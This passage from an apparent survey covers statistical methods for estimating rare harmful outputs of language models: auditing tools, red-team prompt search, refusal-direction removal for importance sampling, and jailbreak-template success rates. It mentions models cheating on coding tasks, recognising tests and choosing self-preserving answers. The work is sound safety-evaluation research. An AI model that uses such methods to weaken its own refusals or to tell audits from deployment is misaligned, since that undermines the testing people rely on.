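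Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model as an auditor and another as a judge. The auditor receives a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a situation to explore. It then plays the user, simulates any tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. The judge scores the transcript on traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditors and three judges, which gave 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested.

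The scores are useful for comparing models but not as rates. Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds offer a good opportunity to deceive, and a model deceives in half of those and in no others. Its deception rate would be 5.5%. If 40 of the 181 did, the same model's rate would double. Anthropic calls the frequency of such seeds "largely arbitrary" and advises reading the scores in relative terms.

Even comparisons can shift when testers improve the scenarios. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, some seemed to have missed the chance to act because it now came later and among more mundane material. A tester comparing the old and new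 scores might have concluded that the models had become more cautious.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures one chosen behavior in depth. In four stages, a model studies the description of the behavior, invents scenarios, plays them out with the target, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result, called the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score at least 7. This rate depends on how skillful and persistent the model playing the user is, because that model adapts to the target's replies and the conversation ends when the behavior appears or the turns run out. The rate therefore differs from an elicitation probability as defined for a fixed prompt.

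Nobody knows the true frequency of these behaviors, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with known quirks. They used system prompts to give a model ten quirks, one at a time, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the original model promoted itself about as much. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

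The choice of model to play the user matters more. One quirk made the target increasingly peppy over the conversation. The altered model scored only about one point above the original when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when other models did. In a test of whether Claude models favor their own work, the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the number of examples or the length of the conversation, but was less stable when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every setup, and that finding is more reliable than any of the percentages.

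Later versions of Petri aim for more realism. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge then compared each audit with a real coding session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the audit for the real session 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its coding tasks about as often as before. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the same materials barely helped, because the situation itself looked like a test. Petri 3.0, which Anthropic handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, includes Bloom and works with an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs, Dish tests the model inside the software that runs it in production, with the real system prompt and tools, so the auditor has less to invent.

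Scenario sets like these support two claims: that the model can show the behavior in a situation someone can inspect, and that one model shows it more than another when both are tested on the same scenarios with the same auditor and judge.

### Searching for extremes

A search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next prompt. The simplest objective is to find the prompt *u* in the allowed set *U* with the highest elicitation probability, or the one whose output gets the highest severity score. A search with that objective tends to return many versions of the same prompt, because small variations on a prompt that exposes a weakness also score well.

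Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best prompt of each type. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models. It stores prompts in a grid, with the kind of harm along one side and the style of the prompt along the other. The program picks a stored prompt, has a model rewrite it to fit another cell, and sends the new prompt to the target. If a judge finds the target's answer more harmful than the one produced by the prompt already in that cell, the new prompt replaces the old one. Over many rounds the grid fills with prompts that cause distinct failures, and developers can use these to see which kinds of harm need work. The share of filled cells depends on how the designers drew the grid and how long the program ran, so it is not a failure rate.

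Investigator agents learn to write the prompts. Li and colleagues first trained a model in reverse, to guess the prompt from the output, and then used reinforcement learning to reward prompts that make the target more likely to produce the chosen behavior. The ideal investigator would produce each prompt *u* with probability

*p*(*u* | *b*) = *p*(*u*) × Pr(*b* | *u*) / *Z*,

where *p*(*u*) is the prompt's probability in ordinary text, Pr(*b* | *u*) is the elicitation probability of behavior *b*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor *p*(*u*) favors prompts that a person might plausibly write. To keep the investigator from settling on a few favorites, Li and colleagues added a training objective that discovers diverse prompts over repeated rounds. Training never requires the value of *Z*, which is what makes the method practical. But *Z* is the sum of *p*(*u*) × Pr(*b*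 | *u*) over all prompts, in other words the overall rate of the behavior on prompts drawn from *p*. A perfect investigator would show what the failures typically look like without showing how common they are.

Reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from, and very rare behaviors provide almost none. A hundred failed attempts look the same whether a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts or never. In June 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, proposed a solution called the propensity bound. The Transluce talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes how a separate proposal model supplies a smoother reward. The proposal model writes examples of the behavior, and the tester computes how likely the target model would have been to give those answers.

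In its simplest form, such a bound follows from a standard inequality. Let *P* be the elicitation probability at a given prompt, *M*(*y*) the target's probability of giving answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the proposal model's probability of writing it. If the proposal model writes only answers that show the behavior, then

log *P* ≥ the average of log(*M*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) over answers drawn from *q*.

Suppose only two answers show the behavior, and the target gives them with probabilities 0.0008 and 0.0002, so *P* is 0.001. A proposal model that writes each answer half the time gives a bound of 0.0008. One that writes them in the target's proportions, 80% and 20%, gives exactly 0.001. A poor proposal model gives a much lower bound, but only sampling error in the average can put the bound above *P*. The investigator therefore gets a usable signal even when the target has never shown the behavior.

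The calculation requires the target's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce says its agents wrote realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It says the bound covers both how often the answers meet a stated criterion and how strongly they meet it. In preliminary follow-up work, Transluce varied one input feature at a time to see which features the behavior depends on.

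### The trade between frequency and extremes

Suppose one prompt in a million in ordinary traffic makes a model give dangerous advice. A random sample of 100,000 prompts will miss all such prompts about 90% of the time, but a sample with no dangerous advice still puts an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random prompts produce no dangerous advice is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. If the tester finds none in 100,000 prompts, they can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 100,000 prompts in that traffic produce dangerous advice, provided that the grader would have caught it.

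A good search might find ten of these prompts in a day. The tester can then measure how reliably each one works, and a developer can study them. But the tester can't tell from them whether similar prompts make up a millionth or a billionth of real traffic. They also give only a lower bound on the worst case. If a search finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the search may have been too weak.

Testers can combine some of the advantages of sampling and searching by oversampling risky prompts and correcting for it afterwards. If medical conversations are 1% of traffic but half of the test, each failure among them gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure elsewhere gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average then estimates the failure rate in real traffic, with much more data on medical questions. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of deployment simulation.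 The correction requires a known probability for every kind of prompt in the test, which an ordinary search doesn't provide. A method called RARETRAP is designed to keep the advantages of both approaches.

### An order of work for a limited budget

Sampling should usually come first, because it exposes faults in the grader and shows where a search is worth starting. For a behavior so harmful that even one instance matters, such as detailed help with a weapon, most of the budget should go to search.

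1. Read a few dozen outputs by hand and compare them with the grader's decisions. Every later figure depends on this, and a rigid grader can create most of the apparent range.
2. Replay recent conversations, or a public collection if no logs are available. If 3,000 replies contain no failures, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Run the previous model on the same conversations, since its known rate in real use helps to show how accurate the simulation is.
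3. Reword the prompts that came closest to failing, along with a few chosen at random. Ten wordings with several attempts each are enough to show whether wording or chance matters more.
4. Write scenarios for the behaviors that the sample could not reach. Freeze the set, the auditor and the judge, and run them on at least one other model for comparison.
5. Search, starting from the worst prompts so far. Set the number of attempts in advance and keep an archive of distinct failures, so that the budget doesn't all go to one weakness.
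6. Test the best finds again with fresh attempts. If a search tries 1,000 prompts ten times each and every one has a true elicitation probability of 10%, the luckiest will probably show the behavior five times out of ten. Only the new attempts give a fair estimate for that prompt.

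## Estimating rare answers to a single prompt

After choosing a prompt, a tester still has to estimate how likely the model is to answer it badly. Chat models refuse most openly harmful requests nearly every time, so the elicitation probability may be one in a hundred or one in a billion, and a tester can't tell which from a few attempts. Testers can repeat the prompt many times, sample from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference, extrapolate from less safe versions, or add up the probabilities of the most likely answers. All of these methods apply to one prompt at a time, and extrapolating to untested prompts takes a further step.

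### Repeating the prompt

The simplest method is to send the same prompt many times and count the bad outputs. This requires no special access, and on average it gives the right answer. But if *n* attempts produce no bad outputs, the tester learns only that the probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, as with randomly drawn prompts. For example, 10,000 attempts without a bad output give a bound of 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 3,000 bad outputs if people send the prompt ten million times. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take 30 million attempts without a bad output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a tester who sees no bad outputs can't tell whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

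If any attempts fail, the accuracy of the estimated probability depends on how many do. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023) explain that researchers studying rare events use the relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the true probability, because an error of 0.001 makes an estimate useless if the true probability is 0.0001. For a small probability *P* and *n* attempts, the relative error is about 1/√(*nP*), where *nP* is the expected number of failures. It is about 32% with ten expected failures and 10% with 100. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about a million attempts.

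Angell and colleagues counted failures in this way for 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request, they drew one output at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1, and a grader model scored each output for harm.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one output | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
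| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first because it answered fewer requests harmfully, but after about 1,000 attempts per request it had answered more of them harmfully. Llama therefore has a small chance of failing on more requests than Qwen does, which makes it more like Model A.

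Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature rather than the number of attempts. Grader errors also matter more as attempts accumulate. A grader that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as answered harmfully even if the model always refused. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the real error rate was well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's refusals.

### Sampling from a less safe model

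Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, draws answers from a different model that gives bad answers more often, then corrects for the difference. As in the propensity bound, *M*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities that the target and this proposal model give answer *y*. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the grader flags the answer and 0 if not, so that the elicitation probability is the sum of *M*(*y*)*h*(*y*) over all answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*y*) leaves the sum unchanged:

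*P* = Σ *M*(*y*) *h*(*y*) = Σ *q*(*y*) × [*M*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*).

The right-hand side is the average of [*M*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*) over answers drawn from the proposal model. To estimate it, the tester draws *k* answers from the proposal, gives each flagged answer the weight *M*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) and every other answer zero, and averages the *k* weights. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every bad answer the target can.

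Suppose again that the target has only two bad answers, with probabilities 0.0008 and 0.0002, so *P* is 0.001. Both proposals below give a bad answer half the time.

| Answer | Target | Good proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bad answer | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| Second bad answer | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.0004 |
| Everything else | 0.999 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |

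In 100 draws from the good proposal, about 50 answers are bad, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. The number of bad answers typically varies by about five in either direction, so the relative error is 10%. Reaching the same accuracy by repeating the prompt would take about 100,000 attempts.

The lopsided proposal does much worse. About 90% of the time, 100 draws contain no copy of the first bad answer, and the estimate is about 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. When one copy does turn up, its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to just over 0.008, about eight times the true value. The average over many sets of draws is still correct, but a tester who runs only one set will usually get the low estimate and see no sign of the problem in the draws.

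The best proposal would give only bad answers, in the same relative proportions as the target does. Every answer would then have a weight of exactly *P*, so a single draw would be enough. Nobody can build such a proposal directly, because that would mean sampling the target and keeping only the rare bad answers.

Angell and colleagues approximate it by weakening the target's tendency to refuse. They compare the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing that direction makes the model comply more often. If they remove too much, the altered model's answers no longer resemble the target's and the weights become erratic. They therefore tune three settings:

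- how strongly to alter the model
- how much of the original model's probabilities to mix in at each token, which ensures that the proposal can write anything the target can
- after how many tokens to switch back to the original model, since the two models then agree on every later token and the weight stops changing

To choose the settings, they draw trial answers to 10% of the requests from a random assortment of proposals. They then pick the settings that give the harmful trial answers the highest probability, giving more weight to answers the target is more likely to produce. They use the same resulting proposal for every request.

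With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary attempts. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, on 20 leading questions for each, and helped most when the behavior was rarest. However, their comparison on harmful requests excluded any request that produced no failure in 10,000 ordinary attempts, so it does not test the method on probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, but an estimate could also be that low because the proposal missed the target's most likely harmful answers.

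Because the estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could compare thousands of harmless paraphrases. Many shifted the probability by orders of magnitude, as in the Phi-4 example. Choosing the highest of the 25 estimates for each request favors overestimates, so they also sampled the target model directly with the worst paraphrases, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The share of requests that received at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

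### When the proposal misses something

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways in which importance sampling fails. The first is that the proposal may give too little probability to some of the target's bad answers. The second is that small differences between the target and the proposal accumulate over a long answer, because the answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If the target gives every token a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight reaches about 17,000 after 200 tokens. This matters for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their method to such models, but they tested it only on non-reasoning models and single-turn requests.

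Yang and colleagues train a copy of the target to produce the rare event and use it as the proposal. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program adjusts this penalty according to how stable the weights are. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need examples of the bad output to build the proposal, but they need a smooth substitute for the event to use as a training objective. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain repetition, even with training included. With 128 draws from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in ten billion.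 But GPT-2 Small is a tiny model, and harmful advice is much harder to define than the presence of a token.

Another approach samples only from the original model and makes more attempts at continuing answers that start badly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then gives each group about the same number of copies and divides the group's weight among them. Suppose 100 unfinished answers have a weight of 0.01 each and only one seems likely to end in harm. The program makes 50 copies of that one, each with a weight of 0.0002, and replaces the other 99 with 50 answers drawn from among them, each with a weight of 0.0198. If five of the 50 copies end in harm and no other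 answer does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001. Because every token comes from the original model, the estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, although bad grouping makes it noisier.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with Angell and colleagues' importance sampling on Llama-3.1-8B. Over five runs of 1,024 samples, the new method's average estimates for three categories of harm were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for importance sampling. This is weak evidence against importance sampling, because in two of the three categories the proposal model gave harmful answers less often than the original model, when it is meant to give them more often. The true probabilities were also between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for plain repetition to do about as well with the same number of samples. In a very small story-writing model, the best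 version of the new method was about twice as efficient as repetition at estimating a rarer event, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Even then, estimates from single runs typically varied by more than the probability itself.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage if the tester later changes the definition of harm. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which made a toxic story nearly seven times as likely, and reused their existing samples. The importance-sampling estimate was then 58% too low, while the weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. The proposal model used for importance sampling had specialized in the most toxic stories and seldom wrote the milder ones that now counted.

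*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities. A program cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and favors versions that score higher on the chosen behavior. It repeats this with several strengths of preference, then combines the results and corrects for the preference. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method measured events orders of magnitude too rare to measure with 4.2 million ordinary samples. However, the search needs a score that changes gradually as an answer gets closer to the behavior, which a yes-or-no grader doesn't provide. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the method found no instances of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

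### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also start from a less safe version of the target, but they estimate the failure rate by extrapolation. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the scores that the two models give to each possible next token before softmax:

blended score = α × (original model's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's score).

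At α = 0 the blend is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The less safe model was a copy of Qwen 3 4B with its refusal direction removed. The program starts at α = 0.95 and moves toward the less safe model in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until the blend complies at least half the time. It then moves back toward the original, drawing up to 100 answers per step, until it reaches a step with no compliant answers. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1.

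For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.8, the line predicts 0.1% for the original model. With 100 answers per step, that 1% is a single compliant answer, and a second would have raised the prediction to 0.4%. A real fit normally uses more points, but those nearest the original model are always based on few compliant answers.

A straight line is plausible because the logarithm of the odds between any two next tokens changes linearly with α. If one token led to compliance and the other to refusal, the line would be nearly exact when compliance was rare. With whole answers, a model may be able to comply in several ways. If the probability of one falls more slowly than the others, the curve flattens near the original model and the extrapolation is too low. Pernice and Aranguri present the line as an empirical pattern that may not hold in other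 settings.

Their headline figure of up to 30 times fewer answers is for sorting prompts rather than estimating probabilities. They took prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100, and divided them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. They then scored each method by the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a random prompt from the group with at least one compliance than to a random prompt from the other group. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain repetition with up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. A method could do very well on this test even if all its estimates were ten times too high. There is good evidence from one small model that Logit Path Extrapolation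 can find the prompts that deserve more testing, but much less evidence about the accuracy of its probabilities.

Unlike the others, this method works for any pass-or-fail result, including whether an automated attacker succeeds at some point in a long conversation. A tester can run the whole procedure on the blended models, where success is common, and extrapolate to the original model.

### Adding up the likeliest answers

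Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, calculate part of the probability directly. In their bounded continuation analysis, the possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token. The full tree is far too large to examine, so they prune it:

1. At each point, rank the possible next tokens by probability. Keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least α, but never more than *k* tokens. (This α is unrelated to the one used for blending.)
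2. Continue until the branches are *L* tokens long.
3. Have a grader label the text at the end of each branch as harmful or safe.
4. Add up the probabilities of the harmful branches, without scaling up to make up for the discarded ones.

If the limit *k* never cuts a set short, each step keeps at least a share α of the probability, so the whole tree keeps at least α^*L*. This guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer. For example, keeping 95% at each step for 20 tokens guarantees only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the total, so the tree could miss up to 64%, which could be harmless or harmful answers.

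Kapoor and colleagues kept 99% of the probability at each step for eight tokens, which alone would guarantee that the tree retained at least 92% of the total. But they also kept at most two tokens at each step, to limit the tree to 256 branches, so the guarantee no longer holds if the two likeliest tokens have less than 99% of the probability at any step. If those two tokens had 80% at every step, the tree would retain only 17%.

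The result is a lower bound if the grader is right. If a tree retains 92% of the probability and its harmful branches have a total probability of 0.002, the true probability of a harmful answer could be from 0.002 to about 0.08. The method can therefore show that a model is likely to misbehave, but it can't show that misbehavior is very rare.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four small models on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. When the models always took the most likely next token, all four had an attack success rate of 0%. The pruned trees still differed widely in the total probability of harmful responses they contained. Kapoor and colleagues then repeated the test with the requests wrapped in each of 18 known jailbreak templates.

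| Model | Harmful probability, original request | Requests on which any template succeeded | Highest harmful probability with the templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

On the original requests, Mistral's hidden harmful probability was about 100 times Llama's. With the templates, three models reached an attack success rate of 100%, but the harmful probability still differed between Mistral and the two Qwen models.

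The first and last columns are values of a score that depends on the attacker's budget, which Kapoor and colleagues call generative-attack susceptibility. If *X_q* contains the original prompt and the *q* others the attacker has tried, the score is

GAS(*q*) = the largest *H*(*x*) over all prompts *x* in *X_q*,

where *H*(*x*) is the harmful probability in the pruned tree for prompt *x*. The score can only rise as the attacker tries more prompts. Mistral has the worst score with no extra prompts, but a better score than either Qwen model with 18, so a comparison of models has to state the budget. The budget *q* counts prompts and ignores repeated attempts. An attacker who found a prompt with a harmful probability of 0.144 and tried it five times would succeed at least once 54% of the time.

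Eight tokens cover only the opening of an answer, so the grader has to guess from them whether the model is about to help. Earlier work cited by Kapoor and colleagues gives some support for judging by the opening, since it found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. To check these guesses, they drew 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template per model, and had a different grader score them. The rank correlation between the harmful probability and the observed success rate ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. Choosing the template with the highest harmful probability for each request succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as choosing a template at random.

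The score is less reliable for picking the single best prompt. When it guided an automated search against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 73.3% of runs found at least one prompt that worked, but the final prompt, selected by score, worked in only 31.7% of runs. Bounded continuation analysis is therefore more useful for deciding what to test next than for reporting how often a model gives harmful answers.

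### Choosing a method

The choice of estimation method usually depends first on access to the model. A tester who uses a commercial service may see only outputs, while a developer can alter the model and read every token probability.

| Method | Access needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Outputs | Finds no failures and leaves a loose upper bound |
| Regenerating endings | Outputs, and the ability to continue a partial answer | The search never reaches the rare behavior |
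| Weighted ensemble | As above; works better with internal activations | Single runs vary widely |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | Weights | Misses bad answers that the proposal seldom gives |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Token scores from the target and a less safe version | The line bends before it reaches the target |
| Bounded continuation analysis | Token probabilities | Discards harmful branches, or misjudges short openings |

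Several of these methods tend to fail by missing bad answers, so a low estimate is less trustworthy than a high one. High estimates are also easier to check. If a method correctly estimates a probability of 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 new attempts should produce about ten bad answers, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 20,000.

A tester cannot practically check an estimate of one in a billion by repeated sampling. The tester can instead build two proposals in different ways, for example by altering activations for one and training a copy of the model for the other, and compare the estimates. If they differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one is badly wrong. Even if they agree, both proposals could have missed the same answer.

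## Estimating the worst case among prompts not tested

A tester who has accurately measured a model's behavior on some prompts still has to estimate its behavior on the untested ones. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, has 875 harmful requests and 397 ways to modify a request, and can apply any three modifications at once. There are 397 × 396 × 395 / 6, or about 10 million, ways to choose three, so the team has about nine billion possible prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts covers about one in a million of them.

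That share is a poor measure of coverage, because what the team can conclude depends much more on how it chose the 10,000 prompts. If it drew them at random, tried each one once and saw no failures, then the average failure rate over all nine billion is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The bound would be the same for nine trillion prompts. But about 2.7 million of the nine billion could still cause a failure every time. If the team picked the prompts by hand, the test gives no such bound. To say more about the untested prompts, a tester has to assume something about how they resemble the tested ones.

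### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Anthropic, February 2025) measures the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test and tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts grows. It assumes that this growth follows a smooth trend and extends the trend to the scale of deployment. The method can use tests in which the model never misbehaved, because a prompt that the model refused once may have an elicitation probability of one in 100 or one in 10 million.

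The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

with natural logarithms. The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −2.2 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half. It rises without limit as *p* approaches 1, so extending a line through the scores can never produce a probability above 1.

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts whose score is above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line,

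log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a value *x* is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(*x* − μ)/β) and μ and β are constants. When *x* is large, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm of the chance is approximately −(*x* − μ)/β, which is a straight line when plotted against *x*.

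Now let *Q*(*n*) be the score that a share 1/*n* of prompts exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among *n* prompts. Putting it into the equation for the line gives log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))). Implementers should use this formula rather than the one printed in the paper, which has −*b* where the previous line of the derivation requires +*b*.

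For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. If the scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Here, −log₁₀ *p* falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds.

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
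|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.45 |

With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99% at 10,000 prompts instead of 0.2%.

The forecast is sensitive to a few prompts. If the cutoff for the top 0.1% had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.0003, about 50 times lower. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 0.1% is a single prompt. The researchers therefore fit the line to the ten highest scores, which makes the forecast less dependent on any one prompt, but ten is still a small sample.

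The same line can be read in reverse to find the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 2.4 billion would produce the behavior more than half the time. Combining the line with the measured values for ordinary prompts gives the chance that at least one of *n* prompts produces the behavior when users send each prompt once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, as with Model A.

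To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models for both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic reports 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model of −log *p*). The lower rate is a considerable advantage in safety testing, because underestimating a risk does more damage than overestimating it.

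Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, because a single run of the model can compute it. Such probabilities were sometimes as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for even a hundredfold difference to matter in practice. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers drew 100 to 500 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

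The researchers also tested whether an ordinary-looking system prompt, such as one for a sales or medical assistant, could make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Over all questions, the forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a developer needs a forecast mainly when no system prompt in the test has made the model prefer such an answer. On those questions the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller.

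None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but a developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion has to extrapolate by a factor of a million. The researchers think the method would extend to that scale, but they found that it tends to overestimate, and that the overestimate grows with the length of the forecast. They chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, and they leave testing whether one of the other two types fits better in a given case to later work. A straight line predicts too much risk if the scores have a ceiling and too little if their tail is heavier than the line implies.

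A more serious problem arises when the tested prompts show no sign of the behavior. If a tester misses the 1% of prompts that always work on Model B, every measured elicitation probability is zero and there is no trend to extend. The same is true of a trick that always works but appears in only one prompt in 50,000. Extrapolation is therefore most useful for behaviors that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next.

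The method also needs many answers even with relatively few prompts, since collecting 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts means generating 100,000. Importance sampling for single prompts could reduce this number, and testers can stop early on prompts that clearly won't be among the top ten.

### Letting the failures guide the sampling

Another way to reach rare prompts is to apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. Wu and Hilton studied this in 2024, before Anthropic's forecasts, on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. Their inputs were random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in no sensible order, and the rare event was a chosen token becoming the model's most probable next token. They ran the models on more than four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method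 to about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the events even once.

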